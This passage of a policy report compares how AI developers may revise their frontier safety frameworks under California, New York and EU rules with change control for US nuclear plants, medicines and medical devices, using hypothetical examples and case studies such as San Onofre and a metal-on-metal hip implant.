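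Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later, it openly removed its promise to pause from its voluntary policy. Its own amendment rules required that openness, but SB 53 probably did not. Anthropic's claim is accurate for commitments in the framework that SB 53 requires, but it overstates the protection for other commitments.

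Some changes don't alter the text of either document. OpenAI says it sets in advance the test scores that would indicate a possible new risk tier, but its framework doesn't include them, so it could raise a score without editing any published text. A company can also change how it interprets a sentence, as critics accused OpenAI of doing in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. That dispute began before OpenAI published its legal framework. Anyone making a similar complaint under SB 53 today would probably first have to show that the disputed rule also appears in the legal document.

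A prosecutor has two possible answers to these gaps. First, the California Legislature defined a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. That definition also fits the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy, whatever the companies call them. OpenAI makes this argument easier by writing that its two documents "together describe" its practices, and by referring readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how it approves releases. OpenAI could reply that the law requires a single framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is.

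The ban on misleading statements is a firmer basis for a case, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. If a company's policy said that it tests every model for biological risks, and it did not, the attorney general could sue. But the ban doesn't stop the company from withdrawing the promise before it stops testing, since a sincere statement of intent doesn't become false when the company later changes its mind.

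Google has no separate compliance document. If it relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to satisfy SB 53, it must publish a justification for every material edit to that framework. The law was already in force when Google released version 3.1. If that version's new condition on reassessing upgraded models was a material change, the log's phrase "more detail" barely describes it and gives no reason for it. Using a single document gives the public more legal protection, but it also gives Google more reason to avoid firm commitments in it.

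### A threshold edit under all three regimes

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, is now large enough for all three regimes to cover it and has signed the EU Code. Its legal framework requires safeguards for any model that scores 60 percent or more on its laboratory troubleshooting test. On Monday 1 March 2027, Larkfield's board raises the threshold to 80 percent. On 10 March, the company releases a model that scores 70 percent and does not apply the safeguards.

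Larkfield must send the AI Office the full new text by 8 March, with a changelog giving the reasons. It must also complete a full risk assessment before the release and write a report for the office explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Larkfield doesn't need the office's approval, and two days is very little time to object, but the office can question the company, restrict the model or start proceedings to fine the company.

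The Code probably doesn't prevent such a late edit. It requires a company to finish approving its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but this rule appears in the section on creating a framework, and the section on updating one has no waiting period. If the rule applied to revisions, Larkfield would have to wait until 15 March.

In California, the edit is almost certainly material, because it determines which models need safeguards. Larkfield must publish the new text and a justification by 31 March, three weeks after the release. By the day of the release, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. If Larkfield wrote in that report that the model was below its threshold, without mentioning that it had just moved the threshold, the attorney general could argue that the report was misleading. New York's deadlines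 would be the same.

All this assumes that the 60 percent figure was in the legal framework. Larkfield could have put it elsewhere.

| Where the 60% appears | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal framework | Larkfield publishes the change and a justification by 31 March | Larkfield sends the change and its reasons to the AI Office by 8 March |
| Voluntary policy only | Probably no duty to publish or justify the change | No framework update to report, but the report on the model must justify the risk |
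| Internal test instructions only | No duty to publish or justify the change | The report on the model must describe the test and how Larkfield scored it |

In the last two cases, the AI Office would learn how Larkfield judged the model but might not learn that the company had previously used a stricter threshold. Signatories must keep track of key decisions and provide that information on request, so the office could discover the earlier threshold if it knew to ask. In California and New York, the public might never learn of the edit.

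### Enforcement so far

Regulators have focused on incidents and have not yet visibly tested the rules on policy revisions. In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reported that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and that the state was also monitoring whether other AI companies were following California's laws.

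California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. According to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations concern OpenAI's conduct and public statements, not an edit to its policy. A ruling might still affect policy changes if it clarifies when a company's description of its safeguards becomes misleading.

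The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Neither California nor the EU seems to have publicly penalised a company over a revised framework by early December.

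New York may be able to fix part of the two-document problem without a new law. From January, the office that implements the RAISE Act can make rules requiring further reports, and the amended act specifically mentions having companies send it their frameworks. The office could use that power to request a redline and a list of related changes to voluntary policies, provided it can show that this would help safety and transparency. In California, a proposed bill would go beyond disclosure. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta and a state senator proposed it to slow the development of advanced AI.

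## Changes to nuclear plants without the regulator's approval

The AI laws in California, New York and the EU let a company change its safety policy first and explain the change afterwards. US nuclear law is stricter about some changes, which a plant's operator can make only with the regulator's prior approval. The operator makes many smaller changes on its own authority and reports them later. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) determines which changes need approval. The rule dates from 1962, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces it.

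### What the licence fixes and what the operator controls

A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set limits and conditions for running the reactor, such as how many emergency pumps must work. To change them, the operator needs a licence amendment. The NRC publishes notice of the request, members of the public can ask for a hearing, and NRC staff give written reasons for approving or refusing the amendment.

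Most of the detail is in a longer document called the final safety analysis report. It describes the plant's equipment and procedures, along with the calculations showing that the plant could cope with accidents. The operator may change what this report describes without an amendment if the change doesn't affect the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria.

This division resembles the one between durable commitments and implementation details in an AI safety policy, except that technical specifications contain many numbers. The NRC fixes even an apparent detail, such as a pressure limit, in the licence if safety depends on it directly.

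The boundary moved in the 1990s. Technical specifications had come to include many minor items, and operators were filing several times as many requests to amend them as in 1969. In a 1993 policy statement, the NRC said this distracted operators and its own staff from the most important requirements and had harmed safety to an extent nobody could measure. Two years later it wrote a test into its rules. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the online text of those rules, lists what must stay in the technical specifications:

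- instruments that warn of serious deterioration in the boundary that holds the reactor's coolant
- conditions that the accident calculations take as their starting point
- equipment that forms the main defence in those accidents
- anything else that experience or risk analysis has shown to be significant for public safety.

Operators could move other requirements into documents they controlled, but the NRC had to approve each move because it changed the technical specifications. The document that received the requirement, usually the safety analysis report, had its own rule on changes. The NRC's written approvals typically included tables showing where the requirements had gone, but Anthropic's 2026 rewrite had no such tables.

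The protection for these requirements later weakened. Until 1999, 50.59 required an operator to get approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) relaxed the rule to require approval only for "more than a minimal increase". An operator could therefore move a requirement out of the technical specifications in 1996 and loosen it slightly a few years later without approval. The practical difference was smaller than the wording suggests, because the industry's guidance already disregarded increases too small to distinguish from uncertainty.

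The NRC said it made the change because a strict reading of the old wording had burdened the industry without clear safety benefits. It also considered its dose limits cautious enough to absorb minimal increases. The industry added that operators had abandoned some beneficial changes when they learned they would need approval. Strict change control can therefore make plants harder to improve.

### The eight criteria

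The current text of 50.59, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires a licence amendment if a change meets any of the criteria below. The examples and numerical limits for the first seven come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the final draft of the industry guide NEI 96-07, which the NRC endorsed later that year.

| The change would | How the criterion applies |
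|---|---|
| 1. More than minimally increase how often an accident occurs | A calculated increase of up to 10 percent is minimal |
| 2. More than minimally increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions | Up to a doubling can be minimal, but removing a backup is not |
| 3. More than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident | Up to a tenth of the remaining margin is minimal, subject to a cap |
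| 4. More than minimally increase the dose from a malfunction | The same |
| 5. Make a different type of accident possible | A change that made several tubes likely to rupture at once could count |
| 6. Make possible a malfunction with a different result | A new vent line might let gas into an emergency cooling system |
| 7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Cutting the containment's design pressure from 55 to 48 pounds per square inch needs approval |
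| 8. Depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis | A new method needs approval unless the NRC has approved it for the intended application |

The operator must apply each criterion separately. If a change makes an accident more frequent but less harmful, the second effect can't offset the first. Such a change is mixed, in the sense used in the first section of this report, and it needs approval under 50.59 whenever the increase in frequency is more than minimal. The seventh criterion requires approval even for a more cautious limit, because the limits on these barriers are central to the plant's safety case and operators seldom change them.

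The eighth criterion covers the calculations that show a plant is safe. An operator may adjust part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, but it can't freely swap a demanding method for an easier one. AI companies are mostly free to make that kind of swap because they keep many of their tests outside their safety policies.

Before 1999, the rule called a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped the term because people took the need for approval to mean that a change was unsafe, though a safe change can also need approval.

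For each change that it evaluates and makes without approval, the operator must record why no amendment was necessary. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation. The NRC may not hear of a change for two years, whereas California gives AI companies 30 days to disclose material changes. NRC inspectors also examine a sample of evaluations every three years.

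Operators evaluate very few changes against the eight criteria. They first screen each change to see whether it affects a function that the plant's design relies on, or the analysis supporting that function. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014) reports a yearly average of about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor. Since roughly one screening in a hundred leads to an evaluation, a mistake in screening can matter more than a mistake in applying the criteria.

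PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that in June 2026 the NRC endorsed an alternative to the eight criteria that relies more on estimates of risk. The president had also ordered the agency in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale.

### How small changes add up

The dose criterion shows what happens when an operator makes many permitted changes in a row. D is the dose now calculated for an accident, L is the legal limit, and G is a lower guideline that the NRC sets for some accidents. An increase is minimal if it is no more than 0.1 × (L − D) and the new dose doesn't exceed G.

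Suppose an accident while handling fuel would give a person at the plant's boundary a thyroid dose of 50 rem, a unit of radiation dose. The limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75. Without approval, the operator may raise the dose by up to a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the limit. That gap is 250 rem, so the operator may add 25, and a change that raises the dose to 70 needs no approval. If the dose started at 25 rem, the operator could add 27.5, bringing it to 52.5. An increase to 65 would then need approval, even though 65 is below the guideline.

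After a permitted change, the new dose becomes the baseline for the next one. The NRC requires operators to judge each change against the plant as it exists, including everything they have changed since it was licensed. If each change uses a tenth of the remaining margin, the share of the original margin left after n changes is 0.9ⁿ, or about 48 percent after seven changes.

The table applies this to an accident with a starting dose of 25 rem, a limit of 300 and no lower guideline.

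| Changes of the largest permitted size | Share of original margin left | Dose in rem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25 |
| 1 | 90% | 52.5 |
| 3 | 73% | 99.5 |
| 5 | 59% | 137.6 |
| 7 | 48% | 168.5 |

No single change exceeds the limit for a minimal increase, but together they multiply the dose almost sevenfold. If the operator had to compare every change with the original 25 rem, the second would already need approval. (Regulators of medical devices use another baseline, the last version they cleared.)

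Where a lower guideline exists, it quickly stops successive increases. With a guideline of 75 rem, the second change in the table couldn't go all the way to 77.25, and once the dose reached 75, the operator could raise it almost no further without approval. For other doses, the legal limit is the only ceiling. The NRC gives the example of control room staff who would receive 4 rem in an accident, against a limit of 5. Raising the dose to 4.5 rem in one change needs approval, because the operator may add only 0.1 without it. But seven successive changes, each the largest permitted, would bring the dose to 4.52 rem without approval.

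Under the guidance, an operator may evaluate interdependent parts of a project together but must evaluate unconnected changes separately, and nobody has to add up their combined effect. Operators probably rarely make seven changes of maximum size that all affect the same accident, so the arithmetic shows what the rule permits but is little evidence of what plants have done.

The NRC's own advisers raised this problem before the rule became final. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Rule* (1999) recommended issuing the rule but said the 10 percent figure lacked sufficient justification. The committee also asked how the NRC would stop frequent use from eroding margins. Some members thought the guideline values gave enough protection. One member, Graham Wallis, objected that a series of such cuts "eventually effectively reduces that margin to zero". He accepted that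 a gradual approach to the limits might be the right policy, but thought the NRC should say so openly. He added that margins exist because predictions are uncertain, and that he knew of no argument that the uncertainty had shrunk.

The guideline values stop the erosion for the accidents they cover, but Wallis was right about doses that have no ceiling below the legal limit. Accident frequency is also less protected than dose. The guidance allows calculated increases of 10 percent at a time, and seven of these nearly double the frequency (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). An increase that moves an accident into a more frequent category always needs approval, but the categories are broad.

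A moving baseline also makes improvements harder to reverse. Suppose an operator cuts a dose from 50 rem to 20 and later wants to return to 50. The increase of 30 rem is more than a tenth of the 280 rem remaining below the limit, so the operator needs approval. Some commenters complained about this after the NRC proposed the rule in October 1998. The moving baseline protects the public's gain from an improvement, but it may also make operators hesitate to record one.

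### Emergency plans

Emergency plans have a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.54(q), which is a closer parallel to editing an AI safety policy. An emergency plan is a document that describes what people will do when something goes wrong. The operator writes it, the NRC approves the original, and the operator must then follow it and keep it effective.

The operator may edit the plan without approval only if its analysis shows that the edit doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets the NRC's standards. The NRC defines a reduction in effectiveness as a loss of the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function, such as classifying an accident or warning local authorities. The operator must report each edit, with a summary of its analysis, within 30 days of putting it into effect.

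Suppose a plan says that radiation specialists will reach the plant within 60 minutes of an alarm, and the operator wants to allow 90. The edit changes one number and does not alter the promise to protect the public. It would still need the regulator's approval, unless the operator could show that the staff already on site can do the specialists' work during the extra half hour. Correcting a telephone number in the plan would not need approval.

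Under this rule, even minimal reductions need approval. Each edit is compared with the current plan, including any edits the operator made alone, but small reductions can't lawfully accumulate without approval. They could still build up if each were too slight for the operator to recognise. The whole plan must meet the NRC's standards after every edit, which gives some protection against this.

Operators judge their own changes, so the definition of "effectiveness" is important. The NRC (2009) clarified the term and explained how to evaluate a change. It also announced that operators must submit any change needing approval as a licence amendment, which brings public notice and a chance to request a hearing.

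The NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)* describes a later proposal to drop the effectiveness test and let operators make all changes without prior approval, while keeping the records for inspectors. That would have left a disclosure system much like California's for AI policies. The test remains, and the NRC's newer rules in Part 53 use the same concept.

### The steam generators at San Onofre

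The best-known dispute over 50.59 concerns San Onofre, a plant in southern California run by the utility Southern California Edison. Its Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators, heat exchangers in which water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils separate water around them. The tube walls help keep radioactive material inside the plant.

The original steam generators were wearing out, and in 2004 Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build new ones. The whole project was expected to cost about $680 million. In June 2006, Edison told the NRC that it intended to replace the generators under 50.59. The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each weighed 23.6 tons more and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. Edison also changed the tube alloy and the bars that limit vibration.

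Edison concluded that it needed licence amendments only for related technical specifications, including the rules for inspecting and repairing tubes. This was normal practice. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59, and only six replacements had followed a licence amendment.

In 2009, NRC inspectors looked at Edison's evaluation for Unit 2 as one of 35 items in a routine check and found no problems. Edison finished installing the new generators in Unit 2 in 2010 and in Unit 3 in early 2011.

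On 31 January 2012, after about 11 months of operation, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak. Operators shut the reactor down quickly. The utility estimated that a member of the public could have received 0.00005 millirem of radiation, one two-millionth of the yearly limit. But later inspections showed that more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had been rubbing against one another. An NRC team reported that eight tubes failed pressure tests, which meant they might have burst in some accidents. Two tubes in Unit 2 had similar wear.

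A design error had made the flow of steam and water inside the generators harsher than expected, and the tubes vibrated until they touched. Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days. In May 2013, a licensing board ruled that the NRC's process for deciding on the restart amounted to a licence amendment, which would have given the public a right to seek a hearing. On 7 June, before that dispute was over, Edison announced it would close both units permanently. The commission later set the ruling aside because the closure had made it moot.

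### What the investigations found

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General concluded in October 2014 that the NRC had missed an opportunity in its 2009 inspection. NRC specialists who reread Edison's paperwork after the shutdown found poorly supported conclusions and gaps in the screening. At least 14 methods of evaluation listed in the safety analysis report had changed with the new generators, but the screening didn't mention them. The inspector general found "no assurance" that the NRC had been right to accept that no amendment was needed.

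In one of the recorded changes, Edison switched from one computer program for calculating stresses to another, and treated this as an adjustment to its existing method. The NRC ruled that it was a new method, so Edison should have asked whether the agency had approved it for the intended application. Inspectors called the violation minor because the change would probably never have needed approval. The inspector general pointed out that the inspectors had relied on approvals for "similar" applications, while the rule requires approval for the "intended" application.

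NRC officials disagreed about whether the replacement had needed an amendment. The leader of the team that investigated the leak thought it had not but accepted that checking only a sample could have missed something. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he couldn't tell, because of possible gaps in the screening. A former deputy head of the regional office thought Edison should have applied for an amendment, and that the NRC would have rejected the design as fundamentally flawed.

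Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), writing for the NRC's staff in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, concluded that the rule was adequate, even for large and complex replacements, and that the problems with Edison's evaluation had not caused the leak. Under separate quality assurance rules, operators are supposed to check that a design works before they apply 50.59, which determines only whether the NRC must approve the change. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design. Edison couldn't have considered the design error in its evaluation because nobody had recognised it.

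The staff were right about the cause, but this doesn't settle whether an amendment would have helped. A review by the NRC's specialists would have given the NRC another chance to find the error, and a better one than a routine inspection of 35 items. The review might still have missed the error, since the reviewers would have had to question the manufacturer's flow calculations. The former deputy's confidence that the NRC would have rejected the design came after everyone knew the design had failed.

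The process caught the changes to the technical specifications, and it left written evaluations that specialists could examine years later. The safety analysis report listed the old methods, so the specialists could establish that 14 changes of method were missing. However, the NRC said it could no longer answer some of the specialists' questions from the available information.

Some members of the public suspected that Edison had designed the generators to stay within 50.59 and avoid scrutiny. Dapas and colleagues replied that this would be acceptable because a design that meets none of the eight criteria adds no more than minimal risk. The industry guidance also suggests redesigning a change so that it can proceed without approval. The argument is sound when the evaluation is complete, but Edison's evaluation had gaps.

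The staff also found a misleading sentence in the industry guidance, which Edison's evaluations had quoted. It suggested that operators could compare a revised calculation method with its previous revision. The rule requires them to compare it with the revision in the plant's safety analysis report, which may be older. Suppose an operator uses revision 1 and wants to adopt revision 4. Revisions 3 and 4 might give nearly the same results even though revision 4 is much less cautious than revision 1. The staff didn't think this sentence had caused Edison's errors, but they decided to warn operators and withdraw the NRC's endorsement of it.

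All these comparisons depend on an accurate safety analysis report. According to the inspector general, regional staff noticed after the leak that the report was missing some of the changes made to San Onofre's steam generators over 25 years. NRC project managers were supposed to review each operator's updates within 90 days, but in the two branches that the inspector general checked, they had done so for only 5 of the 21 most recent submissions. Nine had waited more than a year. San Onofre had submitted six updates over ten years, but the NRC had documented only two reviews of changes to the plant's report. Neither review mentioned the changes that Edison had made under 50.59.

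## Changes to approved medicines and medical devices

A US nuclear operator either gets approval for a change or makes it and reports it later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a middle route for medicines, where the maker gives notice and waits. For medical devices, the agency tells makers which earlier version to compare a changed product with. It can also approve a series of future changes in advance, which is useful for AI software that makers keep retraining.

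### Three grades of change to a drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US submits a new drug application (NDA) covering the drug's ingredients, manufacture, tests and label. After approval, the company must tell the FDA about every change to a "condition established" in the application, beyond the variations the application allows. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (21 CFR 314.70) grades changes by their potential to adversely affect the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

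| Grade | Potential for harm | When the maker may sell the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | The maker switches to a different method of sterilising the drug |
| Moderate | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects | The maker of a protein drug installs equipment of a different design that doesn't affect the process |
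| Minor | Minimal | Immediately, with an entry in the next annual report | The maker replaces a machine with one of the same design |

For changes in the middle grade, the FDA has 30 days to tell the maker that the change needs approval or that the notice lacks required information. If it does neither, the maker may start selling the changed product while the review continues, but the FDA can still reject the change and order the maker to stop selling it. California's AI law also has a 30-day limit, but the period starts after the company has made the change.

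The maker grades each change first, so it could call a major change minor, and the FDA might not find out for a year. But the annual report must fully describe every manufacturing change, however small, and include its date, any test data and a statement that the maker has assessed the effects.

The rule also makes it easier to tighten controls than to loosen them. A maker that adds a purity test to the drug's specification may sell the drug as soon as the FDA receives the notice, but a maker that deletes one normally needs approval first. If the deletion follows a change in an official book of drug standards, 30 days' notice is enough. A maker can usually strengthen a warning on the label immediately but needs approval to weaken one.

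Makers can also get FDA approval for a protocol that lists the tests and results that would show a particular type of manufacturing change to be harmless. Once the protocol is approved, the FDA may let the maker report such changes under a lower grade. Changing the protocol itself requires approval.

### Which details are binding

This system depends on what counts as a "condition established" in the application. An application contains many details, some of which only describe how the factory happened to work. If a company writes that a machine mixed a powder for 20 minutes, the company may or may not have promised to keep mixing for that long.

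The FDA published draft guidance on this question in 2015. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, later addressed it in its Q12 guideline, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management*. Under Q12, the maker proposes a list of "established conditions", the details necessary to assure the drug's quality, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. These details are binding, and the maker must report any change to them. The remaining details are supporting information, which the maker must still supply but can generally change without a filing.

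*A Vision for ICH Q12*, an article from ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, describes a central document that goes with the application. This document lists the established conditions, the reporting grade for a change to each one, any change protocols and any promises the maker has yet to fulfil. Readers therefore don't have to rely on words like "must" or "for example" to work out which sentences are binding.

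ICH illustrates the approach with a powder-blending step, marking which settings are established conditions. The classification depends partly on how the maker checks the result. If a factory blends a powder for 20 minutes without measuring how evenly it has mixed, the time is probably binding, because quality depends on it. If another factory uses a near-infrared sensor and stops blending when the mixture is even, it may be free to vary the time, but the sensor test becomes an established condition. A regulator can leave a detail flexible if a binding test checks the result that the detail was meant to achieve.

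A list of binding details could have prevented the dispute over the five sample tasks in Anthropic's first policy by settling whether the company had committed to those tasks, to a level of difficulty, or to both. A company writing such a list on its own would have an incentive to keep it short, but under Q12 the regulator can refuse a list that leaves out something important.

Agreeing on the list takes work. Citeline's *Why ‘Established Conditions’ CMC Approach Could Generate More Supporting Information, Not Less* reported early signs that the FDA would want new information about the non-binding details too, although the approach was meant to reduce clutter in applications. This is understandable, since a regulator can't easily agree that a setting is unimportant without evidence. Adoption was also uneven at first. According to *US Implementation of ICH Q12*, the EU could already use change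 protocols when ICH adopted the guideline, but had to revise its regulations before it could fully use established conditions.

### When a changed device needs a new clearance

Many medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. High-risk devices are supposed to go through premarket approval instead, a stricter process in which the FDA evaluates the device's own safety and effectiveness.

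After a device is cleared, its maker needs a new 510(k) before selling a version with a major change in intended use, or with any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to changes other than software changes, which have separate guidance. A maker will probably need a new clearance to relabel a single-use device as reusable or to move a prescription device to over-the-counter sale, but probably not to make either change in reverse.

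The word "could" makes the standard stricter than it might seem. If the maker's risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must submit a 510(k) even if the changed device passes all its routine tests. An unexpected test result should also make the maker reconsider an earlier decision not to submit.

The requirement also covers significant improvements, so a maker that redesigns a device to remove a known hazard will probably need a new clearance. The FDA has a quicker route for adding a contraindication, a warning that certain patients shouldn't use the device. Requiring clearance for improvements is stricter than the drug rule's treatment of tighter controls, and it could delay useful repairs. The FDA is concerned that a change can have unintended effects, such as a new sterilisation method that might damage the device's material.

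The threshold for a new submission has been politically contentious. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), the FDA tried in 2011 to replace its 1997 guidance. The industry said the new draft would cause an enormous increase in submissions, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the draft by law. When the FDA replaced the 1997 guidance in 2017, it said it did not intend to change its policy significantly.

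### Choosing the baseline

A device maker often changes a product several times between clearances. Under FDA guidance, it should compare each new version with the device in its most recent 510(k), including any changes made since. If a catheter maker thins the tube wall by 3 percent five times, it must assess the fifth version as having a wall about 14 percent thinner. Once the combined effect could be significant, the maker should submit a new 510(k), even if the latest change was small.

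Unlike the nuclear rule, the device guidance stops small changes from accumulating between clearances, because the baseline stays at the last version the FDA examined. A new submission should also describe earlier changes the maker made without clearance, if they affect anything the first submission would have covered. The FDA can then see most of what has changed since the version it last examined.

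When the FDA clears a new version of a device, that version becomes the baseline for later changes. This makes sense if the FDA has examined good direct evidence that the new version is safe, because the old one is then no longer very relevant. Comparing every version with the original forever would also become absurd as technology changed. But if the clearance rests mainly on a comparison with an earlier device, any weakness in the evidence for that device carries over into the new baseline.

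### The ancestry of a hip implant

The DePuy ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg used FDA records to trace its predicates, their predicates, and so on. They found 95 different devices going back more than five decades, including 52 cup components and 15 heads and sleeves, the parts that form the ball and connect it to the stem.

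In September 2008, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that an unusually large share of patients with the implant needed repeat surgery. DePuy recalled the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". By 2010, the registry for England and Wales had found that about 13 percent of patients with the implant needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

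"Substantially equivalent" allows some difference between each device in such a chain and its predicate. These differences can add up, so the last device may be less safe than the first, which couldn't happen if every device were at least as safe as its predicate. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, call this accumulation predicate creep. They also describe how the ASR XL relied on "split predicates", in which a maker compares separate features of one device with separate predecessors. No earlier device had combined the implant's three features, so evidence about each feature didn't establish that they would work safely together.

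The starting point can also be weak. Chains of predicates can go back to devices that were on sale before Congress created the system in 1976 and may never have been properly tested. A maker can use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

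The implant's ancestry doesn't prove that the chain of comparisons caused its failure. Congress had intended high-risk devices like this one to go through premarket approval, and the FDA had been slow to move them out of the 510(k) process. In an interview with Kim, Redberg noted that even premarket approval doesn't always involve a randomised trial. Still, the registry found a problem within two months of the US clearance, which suggests that patient data could have given regulators an earlier warning. The FDA eventually required makers of metal-on-metal total hips to apply for premarket approval by 18 May 2016. The FDA says it has approved none, so no company can legally sell one in the US.

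Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, to a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories, including tissue-freezing units and ultrasonic instruments. A long ancestry doesn't by itself make a device unsafe, and they think laboratory and other non-clinical testing usually controls the risk from small changes. But they worry that a maker can combine several familiar devices into something much more complex, and that the published evidence is often thin. They cite an earlier study of robotic surgery systems in which only 7.3 percent of clearances included clinical data and 27.9 percent included no supporting data.

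Comparing product codes could be a simple way to find the steps that deserve attention. The FDA gives each type of device a product code based on its use and technology. When a device has a different code from its predicate, the earlier device it is claimed to be equivalent to, the change may be larger than that claim implies. Checking codes is quicker than comparing every technical detail across dozens of devices, though it would miss gradual changes within one category.

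### Changes approved in advance

Under the ordinary rules, a company that regularly retrains medical AI software might need a new clearance for each important update. A predetermined change control plan can avoid this. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the changes the plan lists without another submission. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that Congress explicitly authorised these plans in 2022, although the FDA had already accepted some. In August 2026, an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for countries that want to adopt such plans.

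The FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices dates from August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three components, as the December 2024 version did:

- a description of the specific changes the maker plans, including how the changed device should perform
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance
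- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

The testing protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends test data that wasn't used in training, generally from several sites that didn't supply the training data. The data should also represent the patients who will use the device. These precautions matter because a model can score well on data from the hospitals that supplied its training data and then do badly elsewhere.

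A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't list it, or if the maker can't complete the protocol successfully. In either case, a significant change will probably need a new submission. If the maker releases the change without one, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale. The maker also needs authorisation to change the plan itself. The current guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help makers decide when they need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

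### A permitted and a forbidden update

A hypothetical company makes software that detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its authorised plan lets it retrain the model on X-rays from additional hospitals. Before release, each new version must detect at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs and give false alarms on no more than 15 percent of other X-rays. The test set contains 2,000 X-rays, 400 of which show a collapsed lung, and all of them come from hospitals that supplied no training data.

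| | Pass mark | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found, out of 400 | At least 360 | 372 | 380 |
| False alarms, out of 1,600 | At most 240 | 224 | 272 |
| May the company release it under the plan? | | Yes | No |

The company can release version A without another submission, provided it follows the rest of the plan and records the change. Version B finds eight more collapsed lungs, so some doctors might prefer it despite the extra false alarms. They might be right, but the plan doesn't let the company make that decision. It also can't raise the limit on false alarms to 280 after seeing the result, because the FDA authorised the limit as part of the plan. It can retrain the model again or ask the FDA to authorise version B or a revised plan.

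Now suppose that version A also begins reading children's X-rays. It still passes both tests, but the plan covers only retraining for adults, so it doesn't cover this version. Passing those tests doesn't show that the software works for children.

The fixed pass marks also limit gradual decline, which comparing each update only with the previous version would not do. After ten updates, the software must still find 90 percent of collapsed lungs.

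### What happens to the baseline under a plan

The 2022 law also limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate. If the predicate has an authorised plan, the maker of a later device must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A version changed under the plan can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Predicate creep can still occur, because each clearance creates a new possible predicate.

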